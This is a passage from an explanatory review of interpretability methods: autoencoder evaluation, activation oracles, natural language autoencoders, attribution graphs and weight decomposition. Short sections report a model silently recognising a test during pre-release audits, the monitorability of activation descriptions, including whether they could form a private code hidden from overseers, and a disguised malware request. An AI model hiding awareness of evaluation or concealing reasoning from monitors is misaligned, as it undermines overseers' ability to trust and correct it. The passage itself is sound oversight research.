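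Shi and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, the second measure also ranked 11 of 35 trained autoencoders above one that had been given 4,096 true features and their exact strengths. The audit recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

Small improvements are especially hard to detect. The audit compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly not due to chance, and automated interpretability wasn't one of them. On several scores, a different variant came out best with each seed. The most reliable measure, apart from reconstruction, was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of five.

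The audit couldn't check automated interpretability against known features, because synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe. The score's low noise shows that it is repeatable, but whether a better score means a better match to the network's features remains untested.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

The usual procedure writes a description once and then scores it. In several newer systems, agents (language models that choose and carry out a series of steps) look for counterexamples and revise the description. *SAGE*, a 2025 system unrelated to the evaluation method of the same name, divides the work among several models. One proposes explanations from strongly activating text, another writes new text to test them, a third examines how the latent responds, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation. *Automated Interpretability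 and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar loop on Gemma-2-2B, with an agent that runs code to generate, refine and rank hypotheses.

This should help with descriptions that are too broad. An agent that suspects a latent detects golden retrievers can write text about poodles and see whether the latent fires. But the agent has to think of the right test. If a latent fires on every word starting with S except "short", the agent could test a hundred other S words without finding the exception.

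*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task by giving the agent a description of a concept and asking it to find the matching latent. The agent can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time and see which latents they activate before choosing one latent as its answer. The benchmark then tests that latent on texts the agent hasn't seen and by steering, which means changing the latent's strength and observing the model's output. This is a more demanding check than automated interpretability because the latent has to have the right effect on the output as well as activate on the right texts.

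### Models that put activations into words

Other methods describe a whole activation instead of one latent, so they don't need a dictionary. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers insert the activations at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt and ask a question in ordinary English. The answers to the training questions are known from the text that produced the activations (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026).

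Karvonen, Chua and their co-authors report that the oracles also work on kinds of input absent from their training. On model-auditing tests, they matched or exceeded the best existing interpretability methods. This is good evidence that oracles can extract useful information, but like a probe, an oracle can extract information that the network never uses. When an oracle fails to answer, the concept may be absent from the activations, or the oracle may be unable to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies blind spots for particular concepts, distinguishes between these two cases.

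Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for known answers. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into an English description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

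According to *From Correlation to Cause*, these systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations of frontier models. Anthropic also used them in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6, where they revealed signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training.

But the reconstructor can recover most of an activation from a description that contains false statements. If a user asks about a refund for a broken laptop, for example, a description that says "phone" instead might still produce almost the same activation. Training never requires the verbaliser to avoid such small errors.

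Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions of activations from one publicly released system. The system's verbaliser describes an activation in words, and its reconstructor turns a description back into an activation. The test treated the verbaliser's description as true and checked whether it produced an activation closer to the original than an alternative description did. It did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2 per cent of the time against fluent alternatives with one false claim, where chance is 50 per cent. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

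When another model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the recovered activations moved only 2.1 per cent of the distance to the activation recovered from a description of another activation. This makes it less likely that the explanation is a private code between the two models, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss.

The study is a small draft by a single author, and it assumes that the verbaliser's original descriptions are true. The test also made false claims relatively easy to detect. The reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader can't do, and the false claims concerned the content of the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have caught them. Statements about what a model plans or intends matter more for oversight, but we can't determine from a transcript whether they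 are true.

### When a unit fires and what it does

Even a perfectly accurate description of when a unit fires leaves open what the network does with it. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in ResNet-50, or 0.69 per cent, that never activated on any training photograph. Their visualisations looked as meaningful as those of other channels, although the channels did nothing on those photographs. (InceptionV1 had no such channels.)

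A subtler example comes from a neural network that Lehky and Sejnowski studied in 1988. Some units looked like edge detectors when judged by their inputs, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. The label "edge detector" might have predicted their activity well, but it was the wrong description of their function.

A good score on new text is evidence that a description predicts when a unit will fire, at least on similar text. To show that the network uses the unit, researchers have to intervene on it, as Bricken and colleagues did when they set their Arabic-script latent to zero.

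## How are interactions between features traced?

Even if every latent in a dictionary matched a feature and had a correct description, knowing which latents were active wouldn't show which ones helped to produce an answer. For example, latents for Dallas, Texas and state capitals might all be active when a language model answers "Austin". But the model might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", in which case the Texas latent would be active but irrelevant.

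Interactions between latents are hard to trace by attribution because the path from one latent to another usually runs through neurons. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers of neurons that process each token separately. Suppose latents A and B, with strengths $a$ and $b$, feed an MLP neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, and this neuron excites latent C. When $a=0.5$ and $b=0$, the neuron is off, so a small change in $a$ has no effect on C. If $b$ is 2 instead, the neuron is on and passes any increase in $a$ on to C in full. No fixed number therefore describes how strongly A excites C, and a real MLP has thousands of such neurons between them.

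### Circuits of autoencoder latents

One response is to accept this dependence and measure the effects on the prompts of interest. Marks and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse feature circuits, graphs whose nodes are sparse autoencoder latents at many places in a model. The direct way to find the important latents is to switch each one off and see what changes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues note in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that this requires a separate run of the model for every active latent. Marks and colleagues used gradient-based estimates, which are much faster but less accurate.

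One task was subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". About 100 latents accounted for as much of the model's performance as about 1,500 neurons. But the circuits that the researchers read and labelled were less complete than this comparison suggests, with a faithfulness of only 0.21. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance remains when only the circuit keeps its normal activations. It is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than the model with all its activations replaced by their averages.

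The circuits also relied on error nodes. An error node holds the part of the activation at one place in the network that the latents there did not reproduce, so that the latents' reconstruction plus the error equals the original activation. It can have a large effect on the output, but nobody can say what it represents.

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. The researchers found the latents that affected its answers, judged which of them concerned gender, and removed those. The classifier then did better on biographies where gender no longer matched profession. This method required recognisable latents for the unwanted cue, but not a complete circuit.

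### Replacing the neurons

An autoencoder before the MLP and another after it leave the neurons in between untouched. A transcoder replaces them. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output $y$:

$$a_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat y=c+\sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Shi and colleagues class transcoders as functional replacements, because they imitate a computation where autoencoders only rebuild a state.

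Take a latent $s$ in one layer and a latent $t$ in a later one. Latent $s$ adds $a_s v_s$ to the residual stream, and $t$ multiplies whatever is in the stream by its own weights $u_t$. The direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ is therefore

$$a_s\,(v_s\cdot u_t).$$

The activity of $s$ changes from prompt to prompt, but the weight $v_s\cdot u_t$ is fixed once the transcoders are trained. If $v_s=(2,0,1)$ and $u_t=(0.5,1,-0.2)$, this weight is $1-0.2=0.8$. When $s$ has activity 3 it contributes 2.4, and when it has activity 0.5 it contributes 0.4.

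Suppose $s$ contributes 2.4 to $t$, a second latent contributes −1.0, and the bias is −0.6. The total is $2.4-1.0-0.6=0.8$, so $t$ is active at 0.8. These contributions add up exactly to the ReLU's input, but they don't always match how much its output would change if a latent were removed. Without $s$, the total would be −1.6, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the activity of $t$ would fall by 0.8, not 2.4.

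The formula also leaves out routes through other latents, which researchers have to trace step by step. It assumes nothing rescales the stream on the way, but most language models divide the stream by a measure of its size before each component. It also describes the transcoder, which may not compute its output the way the MLP does.

### One latent for several layers

Many models amplify the same information repeatedly, so a separate transcoder for each layer finds a separate latent for each repetition. For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

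Their remedy was a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent takes its input at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. (A crosscoder, by contrast, can read several layers at once.) The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the latents of every layer up to it:

$$\hat y^{(\ell)}=\sum_{k\le \ell}\;\sum_i a_i^{(k)}\,v_i^{(k\to \ell)} .$$

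On the Copenhagen prompt, this replaced the seven-step chain with latents in layer 1 and shortened the average path from input to output to 2.3 steps, from 3.7 with separate transcoders.

The shorter path may also be less accurate. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, so it misrepresents the mechanism if the model works that way.

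Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had 10 million latents for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Reconstruction error averaged 11.5 per cent for the research model, with 88 latents active per token, and 21.7 per cent for Haiku, with 235 active. They estimated that training a version with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip.

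Substituting the latents for all the MLPs gives a replacement model that can run by itself. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy continuations didn't inflate the figure. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them, so the replacement is too inaccurate to study in place of the original.

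### Building an attribution graph

For a single prompt, the researchers can remove the mismatch between each MLP's true output and the latents' prediction. They run the original model, record the differences, and add them back as constants. If an MLP's output along some direction is 5 and the latents predict 4, an error node adds the missing 1.

They also freeze the attention patterns. An attention head computes a weight for each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens through a fixed matrix. Computing the weights is nonlinear, but if they are held at their recorded values, the copying is linear. Freezing the scale factors of the residual stream removes the last nonlinearity outside the latents. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because the constants force this match, it is not evidence that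 the two models work the same way.

An attribution graph represents this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The strength of each edge from a latent is the latent's activity times a weight, as in the two-latent case above, but the weight now also includes routes through the frozen attention heads. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing backward from the answer stops when it reaches one.

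Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the researchers therefore prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the table of these shares, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of three-step paths, and the total influence of one node on another is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

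For instance, if a "digital" latent supplies 0.5 of the input to a "say D" latent, which supplies 0.4 of the input to the answer, that path has strength 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A direct edge of 0.1 from "digital" to the answer would bring its total influence to 0.3. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer, which leaves roughly 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges.

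A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then sort nodes with similar roles into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

### An acronym from start to finish

One worked example uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

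Three latents were active on the word "Digital". They respond to different spellings and contexts of the word, but for this prompt only its first letter matters, and all three excite the same later nodes. The researchers therefore grouped them into one supernode. They did the same with the latents for "Analytics" and "Group", and with later latents that promote particular letters in particular positions.

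The simplified graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The latents for "Digital" excited latents for saying D first, those for "Analytics" excited latents for saying A second, and those for "Group" excited latents for saying G. These fed latents for "DAG" as a whole, which raised the score of the right answer. Other latents represented being in the middle of an acronym that already had its N. "National" had little influence, and the team suspected this was because it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

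To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of each latent group's activity in the original model. Suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed those for its first letter, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the latents for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those for an acronym starting with "DA". But reversing the latent for saying "A" as the second letter hardly changed the answer. The researchers had to set it to −5 times its normal activity to see an effect, possibly because this group had only one latent while the corresponding group for "D" had six.

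In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific prediction about Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. If the path through Texas matters, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and turned on California latents found on a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model is unlikely to have produced that particular city, so this is good evidence that the Texas latents take part in a real intermediate step.

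### What addition showed about labels

Arithmetic allows an even closer check because researchers can run every possible input, which is only 10,000 prompts for sums of two numbers below 100. On "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. The second path used a latent that fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

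The graph needs intermediate latents of this kind to recognise particular pairs of digits before a later latent can represent their sum. Without them, the later latent's input would be a sum of separate contributions from the two digits, so a latent that fires for both 1+4 and 2+3 would also fire for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which adds up to 5. For the same reason, no neuron reading the compositional code for coloured shapes could respond only to black circles and white triangles.

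When the researchers suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths better than they support the explanation of the exact arithmetic.

The team also found that they had mislabelled latents by relying on ordinary text examples. They had thought the latent for a 6 and a 9 represented answers ending in 5, because such an answer comes next in the text. In a graph, this mistake would show a step's result in place of its input. For most topics, nobody can run every possible input to find such errors.

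### How much do the interventions confirm?

The test's design guarantees some of its agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues apply a change over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at values computed in advance. Within this range, the direct effect of one latent on another is the same linear product shown in the graph, so the test can only contradict the graph on later effects, such as whether suppressing Dallas weakens Texas and then lowers the score of "Austin". The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's actual answer as the most important evidence.

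The teams also made several choices that favour a clear result. They changed whole groups at once, picked the layers where the effect on the answer was largest, and often pushed latents far outside their normal range. In the Haiku study, however, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, with less favorable results. They switched off latents across 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which latents affect which. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors compounded over more layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged most. A graph can therefore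 show the main steps correctly but still mispredict what a particular change would do ten layers later.

### What the coverage figures measure

Two scores describe how much of a graph consists of latents instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the input tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's immediate input comes from something other than an error node.

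For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues list these scores:

| Replacement | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The scores in the first column are nearly equal, and path length probably explains much of the gap in the second. If each step accounts for 80 per cent of its input, a two-step path accounts for 64 per cent and a four-step path for 41 per cent. The cross-layer version does better mostly because its paths have fewer steps where errors can enter.

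The replacement score of 0.61 describes how the local replacement model computes one next token of one prompt, and that model's mechanisms may differ from the original's. The calculation treats the attention patterns as given, so it leaves out whatever produced them. A latent counts toward the score even if nobody can say what it represents. The score therefore doesn't mean that researchers understand 61 per cent of the network, or even of its behaviour on this prompt.

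Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is difficult to quantify precisely, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Tracing may fail most often where an auditor most needs help. One prompt disguised a request for malware by scrambling its letters and capitalization, and Claude refused it. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. Such text is rare in the training data, and the transcoder reproduces the model poorly on it.

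Other groups can now look for failures themselves. Hanna and colleagues released free software that traces graphs in models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Both projects involved people from Anthropic, where the method originated, so they show that the method can be used elsewhere but are not a fully independent evaluation of it.

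### Why did the model look there?

Freezing attention makes the arithmetic exact, but sometimes the attention pattern is the whole explanation. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A model predicts "Sally" because its induction heads attend to the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The attribution graph for Haiku on such a prompt links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. It shows that the model copied the name, but not how it selected that name.

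A multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended gave a similar result. The graph linked the answer "B" to latents on the tokens after option B, but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" latents by hand and showed that they mattered. Their explanation of how these latents direct attention to the right option was still partly a guess.

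Attention is harder to attribute because it depends on two places at once. A head compares the current token with each earlier one, and if both consist of active latents, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,a_j'\,m_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j'$ are the activities at the two places and $m_{ij}$ is a fixed weight for the pair. With a hundred active latents at each place, one head has 10,000 terms for each pair of tokens. The behaviour may also be spread over several heads, in which case studying any one of them could mislead.

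Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between latents. It adds these interactions to attribution graphs, which previously left attention patterns unexplained. However, this enlarges graphs that were already hard to read. The method also depends on the same latents as the rest of the graph, so a feature they fail to identify will be missing from the explanation of attention too.

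Graphs of active latents also omit inactive ones. In Claude, latents for familiar people suppress latents for being unable to answer. Explaining why Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires noticing that the "can't answer" latents are inactive. The researchers found these latents by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method requires already suspecting what to compare.

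### Interference between weights

Each of these graphs explains only one prompt. A complete pipeline would need an explanation that holds for every input, and transcoders seem to offer one, since the weight between two latents doesn't depend on the prompt. Researchers call it a virtual weight because it follows from the latents' directions and isn't stored in the network.

Splitting and absorption already make general accounts difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Even with perfect units, many virtual weights would be misleading, because if features overlap in the space between two layers, the connections between them overlap as well (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*).

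The pentagon is again the smallest example. Suppose a network only has to copy its five features from one layer to the next through the same two dimensions. Each feature should have a weight of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the others, but its actual weights equal the five readings from before: 1, 0.309 twice and −0.809 twice. The four weights to the other copies are interference weights, which don't help with the task.

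In this example, a researcher could discard the interference weights by keeping only weights above 0.9. But if the network also had a real connection of strength 0.2, any threshold low enough to keep it would also keep the interference weight of 0.309. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, whose intended connections had many different strengths. The sizes of its real and interference weights overlapped heavily.

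Two other signs help distinguish real weights from interference weights. First, in a simpler toy network, training twice from different random starts reproduced the real weights, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. Second, removing a useful weight raises the network's error, while removing an interference weight leaves the error unchanged or lowers it. Checking the error for every pair among tens of millions of latents is impractical, so researchers need substitutes that take less computation.

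Attribution graphs avoid much of the problem, and Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for developing them. Two latents that are never active on the same input can have a large virtual weight, but it never appears in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues used the same idea for a general account by multiplying each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from latent $i$ to latent $j$, by how active $i$ tends to be when $j$ is active:

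$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

A weight of 2 between latents that never occur together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5 if the first latent averages 5 whenever the second is on. For a latent that promotes names of games, ranking connections by these adjusted weights put many more sensible connections at the top. However, if one latent always suppresses another, the two never fire together, so the formula assigns zero to a connection that has a real effect.

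### Interference in a trained transformer

Toy networks don't show how common interference is in practice. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for it in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and wrote out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

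Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. A badly learned latent can't be the cause, because this direct path runs from token to token without involving the transcoder.

The researchers then measured two properties of the weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much the model's error rises when they remove it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, which confirms that size alone can't distinguish them. Effectiveness distinguished them better, since nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but the two kinds remained mixed in the middle of the range.

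Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. That still leaves about 100 million weights, over thirty times the number of parameters in the original model. A better filter would not help much, because 47.6 per cent of the weights in a random sample appeared to be helpful on average. Keeping only enough weights to preserve 90 per cent of the total benefit might reduce the number to about 8 million, if removing many weights together has no unexpected effects.

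Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at the latents that Haiku uses for two-digit addition. Most of the virtual weights between these latents made sense, and together they formed a general version of the graph for 36+59. Such a narrow topic involves far fewer latents that could interfere.

Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference is necessary but probably not enough to produce a readable account of the whole model. They suspect the problem lies in the units. Tokens, for instance, might be better described by properties such as language or part of speech, so that one connection between two properties could replace thousands between individual tokens. The transcoder also contained several polysemantic latents. Turner and colleagues propose judging a new set of units partly by its connections, since in a good set the vast majority of connections should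 prove ineffective or harmful, leaving few enough to read.

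## Can the problem be avoided by decomposing weights or training sparser networks?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both learn their units from the activations of a trained network. One alternative is to decompose the network's weights, on the theory that the weights contain its mechanisms. Another is to train a sparser network, in which there is less pressure for features to spread over many neurons.

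### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Because a transcoder replaces part of a network with different units, it may not work the way the network does. Weight decomposition keeps the original architecture. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and looks for components, which are lists of the same length that add up to the original. A component can involve any number of neurons, attention heads and layers. For example, if a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single component could still contain that fact.

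Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, has three aims:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The aims have to be met together, because treating the whole network as a single component would meet the first two, and listing its individual weights would meet the first and third.

The pentagon shows what the method should find. The weight matrix that puts its five features into two dimensions is

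$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.309&-0.809&-0.809&0.309\\0&0.951&0.588&-0.588&-0.951\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ideal decomposition has five components, each of which keeps one column of $W$ and sets the others to zero. The components add up to $W$, and an input with one active feature needs only one of them. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition would return at most two components, and most inputs would need both.

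This decomposition also distinguishes features 1 and 3 together from a weaker feature 2 alone, which produce the same activations in the pentagon. The first case uses components 1 and 3 of $W$, and the second uses component 2. The ambiguity returns in the next layer, because its weights receive identical activations in both cases.

To train the components, the researchers use gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the output on a given input. They then run the network with only the components estimated to contribute most, and adjust these until the output matches the original network's. A further penalty favours components that read from and write to few directions.

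Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first was the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the second was trained to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. It recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

The second network matters because storing features and computing with them are different problems. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to compute all the tasks than a layer needs to store their answers. A list of stored features would therefore leave much of the computation unexplained.

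### Removing parts at random, then on purpose

The original method needs too much memory for large networks, because every component is as big as the network itself. Ten thousand components of a network with 67 million weights would take 670 billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe how its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, got around this. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

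$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its result along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as in the pentagon. Researchers can later group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components.

The successor also replaces the gradient estimates. A separate neural network predicts the causal importance $g$ of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). During training, each subcomponent is then multiplied by

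$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent stays fully on, while an unnecessary one can end up anywhere between off and on. The output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are.

This is stricter than removing all the unnecessary parts at once. If two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same score, removing both leaves the score unchanged. Removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary.

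The stricter rule also discourages splitting. Suppose a network has one mechanism for mathematical text, and a decomposition replaces it with an "algebra" copy and a "geometry" copy. On an algebra text, the first copy alone gives the right result. But the decomposition treats the second copy as irrelevant there, so the random numbers will sometimes turn it on too, making the result up to twice as large as it should be.

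Random removal can still miss serious faults. Suppose that, of 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, half add 0.1 to a score and half subtract 0.1. Random multipliers typically change the score by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the negative subcomponents would raise it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without protection against such choices, the worst combinations could make the outputs worse than random.

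Their adversarial parameter decomposition therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging multipliers, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. Complete resistance would be an unreasonable requirement, because in a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms add small amounts of interference that normally cancel, and an adversary could remove just the half that cancels the rest. To make this harder, the researchers require the adversary to use the same multipliers on many passages, so it can't tailor them to the interference in one passage.

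Training also penalizes subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms. A subcomponent that is necessary half the time receives a larger penalty than two that are each necessary a quarter of the time. On 1,000 tokens, the penalty would be about 4.5 for the single subcomponent and 4.0 in total for the pair, which favors separating the mechanisms.

### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large public text dataset. They split its 24 weight matrices, excluding the word embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 had an average causal importance above one in a million, and about 205 were in use on a typical token.

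They then varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main run. The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders trained on the same model used more latents almost in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. This is encouraging, because a researcher's choice of dictionary size should not determine how many mechanisms a network appears to have. But the penalties still influence how finely the method divides the weights, and two runs can find different subcomponents even if they find the same number.

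In one test, a language model saw several passages that activated a unit and one that did not, and had to pick out the one that did not. The subcomponents did about as well as the latents of ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. For the same number of active units, the subcomponents also damaged the predictions of the model being studied less than ordinary transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared methods trained for the same objective.

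Decomposing weights helps most clearly with attention, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights together make the model attend to recent tokens. They act across several attention heads, so studying any single head would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others changed little. Both subcomponents were necessary on more than 96 per cent of tokens. The method can therefore find units that are almost always in use, which ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to leave out or split.

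The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model completed emoticons with "o". The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. The researchers had picked this task because it seemed to involve few subcomponents.

### The ablations that still break it

If the decomposition is right, the subcomponents marked as necessary should reproduce the model's behaviour by themselves. The table gives the model's average prediction error (2.71 for the original) and the share of the original training computation that was enough to reach the same error.

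| Subcomponents left on | Error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes most of what the model learned late in training, even though it looks small. For comparison, the paper cites a 10 per cent figure for GPT-4 when an autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced the activations at a single layer. Such percentages are hard to compare between models because they depend on how efficiently each was trained.

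The adversary does far more damage. It changes only parts that the decomposition marked as unnecessary, but after 20 steps of searching it had moved the model's predictions away from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token equal probability would score at most about 11, so by 160 steps the altered model was confidently wrong.

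Some of this may be the harmless interference described above. But the adversary had to use the same multipliers across 128 passages, so faults in the decomposition are a more likely explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better resistance is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough. Resistance matters for a complete pipeline because it determines whether explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of subcomponents explains a passage about brackets and another explains a passage about pronouns, the two sets together should work on both passages.

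Even a perfect decomposition would leave the nonlinear steps to be explained. The team's graphs show how strongly subcomponents influenced one another, but a graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output. The team has made only preliminary attempts to describe how subcomponents combine inside neurons.

### What it would take at larger scale

The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. By the dimensions they give, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. They suggest improving the designs of this network and the adversary, and decomposing a model on only a chosen subset of its inputs. Using a subset might take much less compute, but it would miss mechanisms used only on other inputs.

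Weight decomposition has therefore changed the problem of distributed representations more than it has solved it. Researchers no longer have to assume that a mechanism fits inside one neuron, head or layer, and the method can separate overlapping features in the toy networks, where the right answer is known. In a language model, they still have to show that the pieces are mechanisms of the network rather than artifacts of the method, and the adversary's success suggests that some are artifacts.

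### Softmax linear units

The alternative is to train a network that is easier to take apart. An early attempt by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP layers of language models. Instead of treating each neuron separately, the new function makes neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where softmax turns the inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest.

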